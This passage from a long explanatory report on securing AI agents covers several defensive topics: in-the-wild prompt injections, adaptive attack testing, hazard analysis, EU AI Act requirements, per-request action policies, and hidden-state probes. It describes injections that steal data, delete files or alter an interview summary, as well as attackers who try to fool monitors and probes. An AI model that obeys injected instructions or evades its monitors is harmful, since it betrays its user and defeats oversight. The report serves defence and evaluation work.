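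Evidence about what attackers do outside laboratories is thinner. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for typical phrases from prompt injections, had Gemini judge which ones looked out of place, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of what they found was fairly mild:

- pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone;
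- requests to add context to a summary;
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business;
- instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site.

A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, with little sign of the advanced techniques security researchers had already published. The number of malicious pages grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave only this relative increase, so readers cannot work out how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

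The study supports the claim that most attackers had not yet found prompt injection worth much effort. But a search for known phrases misses attacks that avoid them, as careful attackers would. The archive also leaves out most social media and cannot contain private email, which is how the stranger reaches the mail assistant. Google itself expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more damage and automation is making attacks cheaper.

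Other companies have found attempts in the places they can observe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts discovered in March 2026 that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead the AI that checks for malicious code. Cloudflare sells security services, so it has a reason to publicise such threats, but the scripts show that somebody was targeting a working defence rather than a benchmark.

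### What a convincing test report would contain

A developer cannot prove by testing that a defence is secure. As Nasr and colleagues put it, all an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much that failure is worth depends on how hard somebody tried, so a report should let readers judge the effort. For the mail assistant, it would include:

1. what the attackers wanted, what they could see and change, and whether they knew how the defence worked;
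2. who or what attacked, with the hours, money and computing power they spent;
3. the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, with the defence on and off;
4. the number of separate tasks, and the range of true rates that the result allows;
5. how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often that judgement is wrong;
6. how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completed, and how often it asked its owner for approval;
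7. the date, the exact version, and a way for outsiders to attack it themselves.

Reports most often fall short on the first two entries. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of the method. The attack succeeded 4.76 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 23.2 per cent on another. Publishing the second figure was candid, but the test used one kind of attack, prepared in advance, throughout. It therefore shows what an informed attacker can do without learning from failures.

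When few attacks succeed, a judge's errors can outnumber the real successes. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) used a language model to decide whether jailbreaks had worked, and the model was right 92 per cent of the time. Suppose such a judge is wrong about 8 per cent of successful attacks and 8 per cent of failed ones, and the true success rate is 1 per cent. The measured rate would be about 9 per cent, and nine out of ten of the recorded successes would be mistakes. A judge that attackers can fool may instead miss real successes. Because judges can be wrong, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

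Lempinen and colleagues also recommend repeating each test, because a model's output varies from run to run. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates of 89 and 83 per cent for what appears to be the same attacker and target. A six-point difference between two products may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

Designs that control an agent's actions from outside also need testing against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows the policy and can target both the labels on data and the person who approves exceptions. The tests would count requests for approval as well as successful attacks, because people approve carelessly when they get too many requests.

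## Whether safety and security requirements can be written precisely

Testers can only decide whether the mail assistant passed if someone has written down what it must not do. "Keep the owner's mail private" is too vague. One tester might count a leaked subject line as a failure and another might ignore it, and neither would know how many leaks in a thousand attempts are too many.

Engineers make safety requirements more precise through hazard analysis, which starts with a harm and works back to the events that could cause it. For security requirements, they start with a threat model and work forward from what the attacker can do.

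### From a harm to a rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a hazard analysis of an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. In its example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague, even though nobody has attacked it and every tool works as designed.

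Their method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use to find dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly. For the mail assistant, it might go like this:

1. List the people with a stake in the system, such as the owner and the people who write to her.
2. Write down what each of them values and turn it into a loss. The owner values privacy, so one loss is that the wrong person reads her medical letter. Her correspondents value prompt replies, so another is a missed deadline.
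3. Find the situations that could lead to a loss. The assistant may have the medical letter open while it writes to somebody else.
4. Check each action for four kinds of mistake: the system acts when it shouldn't, fails to act when it should, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The assistant might send the letter to the wrong Dr Smith, never send it, send it before the owner has corrected it, or send two pages out of three.
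5. Write a rule against each mistake that matters, such as "the assistant attaches a medical document only if the owner has confirmed the recipient".

Engineers who use a language model to help with this work need to analyse that tool too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds that they introduce their own hazards. For example, a tampered system description can steer the whole analysis.

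### From an attacker to a rule

The threat model for the mail assistant might describe a stranger who knows how the assistant works and can send any number of emails, but doesn't have the owner's password. The stranger controls everything in those emails, including attachments, calendar invitations and links to web pages. The stranger wants copies of private mail or a payment. For each combination of ability and aim, the engineers ask what would make the attack fail. One answer is the rule that no text from outside may add a permitted recipient.

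Both routes can produce nearly the same rule but give it different importance. In the hazard analysis, confusing two Dr Smiths is a rare coincidence, and engineers may reasonably accept a small risk of it. But an attacker can open an account in Dr Smith's name at any time, so the frequency of such confusion in ordinary mail doesn't show how great the danger is.

In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of the problems that design shortcuts cause later. They criticise earlier research for mostly treating safety and security separately, although a failure of either can lead to a failure of the other. A team that separates them could easily write safety requirements and security requirements that no system can meet at the same time.

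### Three ways to write the same requirement

A requirement about private mail can take at least three forms, which differ in what counts as evidence.

| Form | Requirement for the mail assistant | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No private data goes to a recipient the user did not name, whatever a message says | A proof or inspection showing that every way of sending data passes through one check, and that the check is correct |
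| Statistical bound | An attacker who knows the design and sends up to 100 emails per mailbox gets private data out of at most 1 per cent of mailboxes | Attacks on several hundred test mailboxes by people or programs that adapt to the defence |
| Process duty | The developer lists the threats, tests against them before each release, documents the results and monitors the product afterwards | Dated records that an outside auditor can compare with the product |

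The invariant, which looks the most precise, depends on what "private", "named" and "goes to" mean. If the owner writes "send it to my landlord", she has named a person but not an address. A summary of a medical letter is presumably private too, so Doshi and colleagues specify that information derived from private information is at least as private as its source. EchoLeak showed that a request for an image can carry data out, so "goes to" has to cover more than email.

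Once engineers have settled the definitions, they can check the rule by computer. Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analysis program searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. When the model had no rules, the program quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The result covers only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, and somebody would still have to show that the real software matches the model.

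The statistical bound needs fewer definitions but a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to attack about 300 mailboxes without a leak to support the 1 per cent limit, or 30,000 emails at 100 per mailbox. If one mailbox leaks, they need about 470 in total. A system that meets the limit could still leak from 10,000 mailboxes if somebody attacked a million. The bound also stops being credible when a better attacker appears, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's results against Gemini 4 Argon illustrate. However, developers can use such a bound for failures that no invariant captures, such as a hostile email that makes the assistant's summary misleading.

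A process duty is the easiest of the three to audit, and the weakest. A developer could test carefully, find a serious flaw, document it and release the product anyway, without breaking a duty that only requires testing and documentation. But a process duty also applies to threats nobody had thought of when the rule was written, because the developer has to keep looking for them.

### When safety and security conflict

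Doshi and colleagues wrote two requirements for their calendar agent. Its emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and it must promptly notify everyone else invited whenever it changes an event. A cautious developer could satisfy the first requirement by blocking all email once the agent has read the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so it could never send the notifications that the second requires.

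They deal with this by sorting actions into four groups. The software blocks some outright, such as putting private data in an email. It requires others, such as sending each participant one message after a change. It allows the first such message without asking, and it leaves doubtful cases to the user, such as whether to give a private reason for the change. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, so it has nothing private to reveal. This is better than ranking the two requirements because the agent can meet both.

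The conflict is more dangerous when the system controls a machine. Suppose a driverless car on a motorway detects signs that someone has altered its driving software. Security is a reason to shut the software down at once, but safety is a reason to keep steering. As an invented example, say that stopping in the lane causes a crash one time in 100, and that a real attacker would cause a crash half the time during the 20 seconds it takes to reach the hard shoulder. Driving on is then safer if fewer than 2 per cent of such alarms are real. In practice, nobody knows these figures in advance.

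Engineers therefore try to avoid that choice. They can give the car a small separate controller that steers it to the hard shoulder, after which the car cannot restart until a mechanic has checked it. This controller resembles the backup controller in runtime assurance, but it should also share as little as possible with the main software, because an intruder who has altered one may have altered both.

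Updates create a similar conflict. Security engineers want to fix a known hole within days, while safety engineers may want weeks of tests before anyone changes the software that controls the brakes. Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping the parts that connect to the internet separate from the brakes, so that most urgent fixes don't affect braking. Where a conflict remains, the team has to decide beforehand which harm is worse and write the decision down. For example, a clinic that uses the mail assistant for appointment reminders might decide that, during a suspected attack, the assistant will do nothing except send fixed reminders to saved addresses.

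### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets both kinds of requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The mail assistant probably isn't high-risk when it only handles its owner's private mail, but it might be if an employer used it to rank applications. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| Paragraph | What it requires | How precise it is |
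|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained throughout the system's life | No definition of "appropriate" |
| 2 | The Commission encourages benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness | A duty for the Commission, not the developer |
| 3 | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it | Easy to check, but sets no minimum |
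| 4 | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Suggests backups and fail-safe plans without requiring them |
| 5 | The system resists outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Lists types of attack but sets no success rate |

The third paragraph is the most concrete, but it covers only accuracy. A developer could report that a system is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs without giving an attack success rate.

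The fourth paragraph concerns faults and anomalies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The new images may differ enough from the training images to change the model's answers, although nothing has broken. The paragraph also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become later training data. For example, a hiring tool that learned from decisions it had influenced could gradually reinforce its own mistakes.

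The fifth paragraph lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but it fits the general duty because a hijacked agent is no longer doing what its user wants. It is less clear whether the duty covers jailbreaks, since the attacker may be the model's authorised user rather than an "unauthorised third party".

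Most of Article 15 therefore sets goals and leaves others to decide how to meet them. It also does not rank resilience to faults above or below resilience to attacks, so developers cannot use it to decide whether a system should keep running or shut down.

### The European standards that are meant to fill the gaps

Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

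The work has taken longer than planned. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards and other support were available. The amended law, in force since 27 July 2026, instead sets new fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The duties could therefore begin before all the standards are ready.

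EN 18286, the first important standard to be finished, covers quality management, so it mainly contains process duties. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the standard's adoption date and 14 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply as a harmonised standard. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development.

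The cybersecurity standard matters most for the fifth paragraph of Article 15. A draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), came out in May 2026, and the public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For each type of attack in Article 15, the draft has separate sections on prevention, detection, response, repair and limiting the damage. It also has a section on threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which fills a gap in the Act.

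The draft promises objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, and it covers what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge. But its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain success rates for many kinds of system and attacker. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, developers may use another measure, provided they justify this in their documentation. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. This flexibility is sensible because the right limit depends so much on the product, but two developers could follow the standard and end up with very different levels of protection.

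CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the first round of consultation goes well. They would then deal with comments from that round in the next version, so a known weakness could stay in the published standard for some time.

### What other standards require

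The European telecommunications institute ETSI has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, that sets general duties rather than precise limits. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers have to assess threats, protect their models and data, and test systems before release, and operators have to keep logs. An auditor can check whether developers and operators did these things, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

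The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks in 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. It sets no requirements, but developers can use it to write threat models that others will understand. In December 2025, NIST released a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to uses such as AI agents, with early drafts in 2026. The profile and the adapted controls are generally voluntary, and they describe outcomes and controls without setting pass marks.

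Road vehicles have had safety standards for longer, with separate ones for faults (ISO 26262), for functions that work as designed but handle a situation badly (ISO 21448), and for attacks (ISO/SAE 21434). ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the first two to AI. To follow it, manufacturers need to derive requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, show that the training data is suitable, and argue with evidence that the result is safe enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report and contains no requirements. It sorts AI components by whether engineers can apply existing safety methods to them fully, partly or not at all. This classification is useful because it includes components that existing methods don't cover.

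Experts seem to want more measurable requirements. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. They ranked specifications for high-level red-teaming second among the most cost-effective projects, and rules for what agents may do third among the most important. Some of the authors disclose that their companies sell related services, so they could profit from these recommendations.

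### Turning a request into a policy

Sceptics can argue that standards bodies leave out the numbers and rules because nobody can write down the most important requirements. The owner of a mail assistant, for example, mainly wants it to do what she means, which changes with every request. Bengio and colleagues give this view some support, warning that a written goal can differ from the intended one even when a system serves one person whose wishes never change. They consider the problem fundamentally unsolvable when people disagree about how AI should behave, although voting and similar procedures can produce acceptable compromises.

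*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes translating a request from ordinary language into an enforceable policy as an open research problem. Ideally, the policy would allow exactly the actions that the request allows in every situation. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. Researchers would first have to define words such as "sensitive", then find a reliable way to compare the policy with the request, and finally limit how far the two can differ.

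The most detailed recent attempt comes from Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A fixed rule that allows payments also allows theft, and one that forbids them prevents the refund. Sapien writes a new policy for each request:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the policy.
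2. The policy specifies which actions may follow which, and with what values. Here the agent must first list the user's transactions, and may then pay only someone who sent money in the past week, and only the amount they sent.
3. If the user refers to a document, as in "do the things on my to-do list", the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills after the agent has fetched that document.
4. If ordinary code cannot check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a report, the policy can put a yes-or-no question to another language model.
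5. A reference monitor enforces the policy and tells the agent when it refuses an action, so that the agent can try something else.

The team assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and can fool every language model that reads outside content, then checked whether each policy would still allow any series of actions that achieves the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools that another language model call wrote for each task. The table shows the share of attack goals that each policy ruled out.

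| Test | Attack goals | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, short tasks, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Part of Toolathlon, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without any policy. Most of the losses reported for CaMeL are much larger, though the experiments differ. The main drawback was slower execution. An average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without it.

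Many attacks on AgentDojo need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task, so even a crude list stops them. The team instead designed the Toolathlon attacks to misuse the tools the task needs, and Sapien let through about a third of them on the full set.

On both benchmarks, more than 80 per cent of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text rather than on careless policies. In one Toolathlon task, for example, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants the agent to change a rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so no rule about tools and files can catch the change. Another language model might notice it, but the team assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

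The sceptics are therefore right about meaning, at least for now. They are also right about vague requests. Tiffany and colleagues concede that if the owner writes "handle my inbox", Sapien will produce a broad policy that may allow harmful actions. If she writes "reply to Bob" and has emails from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either.

### Whether models or users should write the rules

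Another objection is that the approach is circular. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that if the model being controlled also writes its own policy, an attacker who manipulates the model may get a more permissive policy. Sapien avoids the most direct form of this attack by hiding outside content from the model that writes the policy. But that model still reads the tool descriptions, which Sapien assumes are accurate. Many tools come from independent developers, and no central authority checks their descriptions.

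A model can also make unintentional mistakes. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, report that even leading models often write access rules that don't match the intended meaning. They trained models on scenarios with verified solutions in Cedar, a formal language for such rules. Models without this training rarely wrote valid Cedar, but when they did, the logic was often correct. Part of the problem is therefore grammar, which training can fix. However, a new request from a user doesn't come with a correct policy to compare against, as the training scenarios did.

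*ActGov* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from such mistakes. A language model proposes changes to the rules, and a program puts them into use only if it can prove that fixed invariants still hold. This blocks some dangerous policies, but a policy can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong for the task. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes that rules can give the same answer every time without being correct or complete. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the researchers checked the policies their model had written by hand, but still concede that some may be too strict and others too loose.

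One reason to let users write the rules is that they know what they want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

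The group that set rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show that writing rules caused the extra approvals. But it suggests that people find it hard to commit to a firm rule before they know the case, which is the difficulty the sceptics describe.

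### What a partial policy can rule out

Defenders of written policies can accept nearly all of this and reply that a policy doesn't have to capture everything the user means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that explicit rules are useful even when incomplete, because people can see why the software refused an action and analyse the rules without waiting for an attack. Sapien's results support this, since its limits on tools, order and values still apply when an attacker fools the language model that answers one of its questions.

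The mail assistant's developers could write rules for "handle my inbox" without knowing what "handle" means. They could forbid payments and permanent deletion, and allow at most five emails a day to new addresses, all without attachments. A hijacked assistant could still reveal something private in those five emails, which might be serious. But it couldn't empty the mailbox, transfer the owner's savings or email her medical letter as an attachment to a thousand strangers.

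Doshi and colleagues would go further and give each agent a narrow task, because they doubt that anyone can state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. An agent that only moves meetings has few reasons to send messages to a new address, so its developers can make the rules much stricter without making it much less useful. Companies that sell general assistants could still apply separate narrow policies to common jobs such as scheduling or paying bills.

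Neither approach can determine whether the interview summary is accurate. Developers can set a statistical bound on failures of that kind and test it against attackers who adapt, and the employer can have someone compare the summary with the original feedback before rejecting anyone.

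## Whether the inside of the model must be understood

Comparing the interview summary with the original feedback can show that the summary is wrong, but not why the agent made the change. People disagree about whether the developers need to know why. The disagreement comes from the term "well-understood" in the 2016 plan, which can mean two things.

On one view, people understand a system when they can predict its behaviour within stated limits. Medicine often relies on this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years based on its observed effects in patients before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain.

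The opposing view is that such experience only covers cases like those already seen. Without knowing the mechanism, nobody can predict how a system will respond to a new kind of input, and attacks and anomalies are usually new. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for attacks, because attackers search for inputs that make a system fail, while nobody is searching for the patient whom aspirin would harm most.

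### What governments and developers hope to gain

The US government has adopted some of the second view. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the government's plan, experts know in general how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. According to the plan, this makes it hard to predict what a model will do, and so hard to use it where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that the defence research agency DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security holes and transparency.

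A month earlier, the think tank CNAS had asked for federal money for similar research. Its *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) warns that the lack of interpretability "creates significant operational risks" and slows adoption by public bodies.

Developers who already use a model's internal activity in their products have the narrower aim of catching attacks cheaply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting users who want help with cyberattacks. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request could double the cost, so Google DeepMind instead reads the internal activity of the model that answers the request. Google now uses detectors of this kind in Gemini. Anthropic runs them on the outside content that its agents read, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation,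 Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

### How to train a probe

These detectors are called probes. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the layer's hidden state, and the model has to compute it anyway. A probe is a small classifier that reads the list. To train one that detects prompt injections, developers can proceed as follows:

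1. They record an agent at work and label each moment 1 if it has just read an injection and 0 if it has not.
2. For each moment, they save the hidden state h at one layer, just before the agent starts its reply.
3. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b, which gives a score z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.
4. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability.
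5. A training program adjusts the probe's weights and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model itself does not change.
6. The developers choose a threshold, and the software sends anything above it to a slower, more careful check.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1, −0.5 and 2, with b = −1.5. The score would be 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 2, and the probability of an injection would be about 0.88. A real probe of this kind has 3,584 weights when the model it reads has 7 billion weights.

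Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. On saved jailbreaks, their all-layer probe missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks. It did almost as well as the better of two separate classifiers, but flagged more harmless science questions.

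### Signals that the model does not act on

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on AgentDojo runs in which the type of task, the attack and the agent's basic instructions were all new. These scores are slightly inflated because the team used the test results to pick each model's best layer. But 256 training examples were enough for a score of about 0.91 on one model, so the signal is not hard to find.

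The models often obeyed the injection anyway. The team calls this a gap between knowledge and action, and built a defence that tries to close it. When the probe's score is high, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. The defence cut the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo settings from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

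Internal activity can also reveal attacks that leave no visible trace in the answer. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a test in which a planted instruction made a medical model leave out signs of disease. The researchers translated the model's internal state into words, then gave a judge either that text or the model's answer, without the input. The judge detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the internal state and in 2 of 50 from the answer, with almost no false alarms on clean inputs. This is some of the best evidence for looking inside the model, because a reference monitor cannot stop an attacker who only wants a wrong answer.

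### What a probe has really learned

A high score doesn't show that a probe detects injections. Kale and Vishwanath, at Georgia Tech, built a detector that used seven numbers, such as how many messages the agent had exchanged and how long the latest text was, without using the model's internals. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual AgentDojo test, close to the probes' scores. Injections in this benchmark arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a detector can score well by learning when attacks tend to come.

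Testing on new tasks doesn't expose this shortcut if the new tasks have the same pattern. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, and with harmless text in the attack's format. They then added such harmless cases to the training data. The table shows the median percentage of cases that the probes flagged across six open models.

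| What the agent had just read | Usual training, familiar applications | Improved training, familiar applications | Improved training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary text, with no injection | 80 | 17 | 6 |
| A harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98 | 11 | 10 |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90 | 33 | 15 |
| The attacker's request without its formatting | 98 | 96 | 58 |

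Only the last row contains attacks. With the usual training, the probe raised an alarm at almost anything that arrived at the right moment, and would have sent about 315,000 of every million texts to the slower check. The improved training reduced this to 74,000. In applications the probe had not seen, though, it missed many of the attacks without formatting. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

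The same data improved a simple filter that only counts words, which then distinguished formatted attacks from the matching clean text at least as well as the probe did. The probe was better at catching attacks without formatting, and its threshold worked much better on new applications. When thresholds were set on the old applications, the probe caught 82 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in the new one, compared with 38 per cent for the word filter. Setting them on the new application's own traffic reversed the order, with the filter catching 87 per cent and the probe 74 per cent. Reading the inside of the model therefore has some advantages, but they are smaller than the first scores suggest.

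### When the input changes

A Google DeepMind team found a different weakness when they moved from short requests to inputs of up to a million tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmful cybersecurity requests that each of three detectors missed.

| Kind of request | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Hidden in a very long input | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
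| Combined with a known jailbreak | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 500 tokens in a million score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This also carries a risk, because a longer input has more chances of causing a false alarm. One probe that relied on single tokens flagged 44 per cent of harmless long inputs.

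Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the improved probe and sending the 8 per cent of cases where its output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either model alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison is large.

### The case for doing without

A probe is also a poor example of understanding a mechanism. It reduces thousands of internal numbers to one score and doesn't show how the model produced them or what it will do next. Dong and colleagues tried to describe in words what their probes respond to, and the best description differed between models. For some, it was that a risk of prompt injection is present, and for others that a tool's result seems to contain malicious instructions. The most informative layer also varied, from the second of 32 in one model to the 38th of 78 in another.

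People who think prediction is enough can point out that developers manage without such explanations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models to see whether they could predict a probe's error, defined as 1 minus its AUROC. With a million labelled examples of true and false statements, the error for one family of models closely followed

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

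where N is the number of weights in billions. For the largest model, with 72 billion, the formula gives 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056. Each doubling of the model's size lowers the error by about 14 per cent, so halving it would take a model about 23 times as large.

They fitted formulas of this kind to small models on six tasks, then predicted the error for the next larger model. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. A safety team can use such predictions to decide how many examples to label, even if nobody knows why the error falls at that rate. But the constants differ between model families and tasks, and every new model still needs a new probe.

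Attackers are a harder problem for probes. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs that make the hidden states look harmless, but they didn't test such attacks. Dong and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on two models, and their probes still scored above 0.99 against an automated search. But that search was rewarded for hijacking the agent, not for evading the probe. In another test they added a sentence telling the model not to represent the attack internally, which is a weak substitute for searching for inputs that evade the probe.

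The Google DeepMind team, which includes interpretability researchers such as Neel Nanda, writes that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and that preventing such attacks may be impossible. If attackers can fool both the model and the probe inside it, developers still need limits enforced by separate software, which work even if no one can explain the model.

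### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers can trace each safety requirement for conventional aircraft software to the code that fulfils it, but they can't do this for a neural network, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. As a practical compromise, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has developed the concept of learning assurance for systems that learn from data. The developer provides evidence about the data, the training and how well the system works on data that wasn't used in training.

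The developer of a network that finds runways in camera pictures might list the permitted weather, light and types of runway, and show that the training pictures cover all of them. The developer would then test the network on separate pictures. Neither step would require anyone to explain what each weight does. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent approaches without a missed runway would support a failure rate below one in a thousand under those conditions.

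In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. The agency describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Its main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the requirements cover transparency, human oversight and data management, and that they apply throughout a system's life.

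The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA has postponed reinforcement learning, systems based on written knowledge, hybrids and generative AI. The blog 120magl says the proposal also excludes systems that keep learning while in use and those whose failure could be catastrophic, though EASA's short summary mentions neither exclusion. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

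EASA's compromise mostly follows the first view, since EASA asks for justified predictions under stated conditions. The compromise suits a runway detector much better than a mail assistant, because the assistant uses a generative language model and its owner may ask it for anything. Even for the runway detector, a developer would need separate evidence about attacks.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

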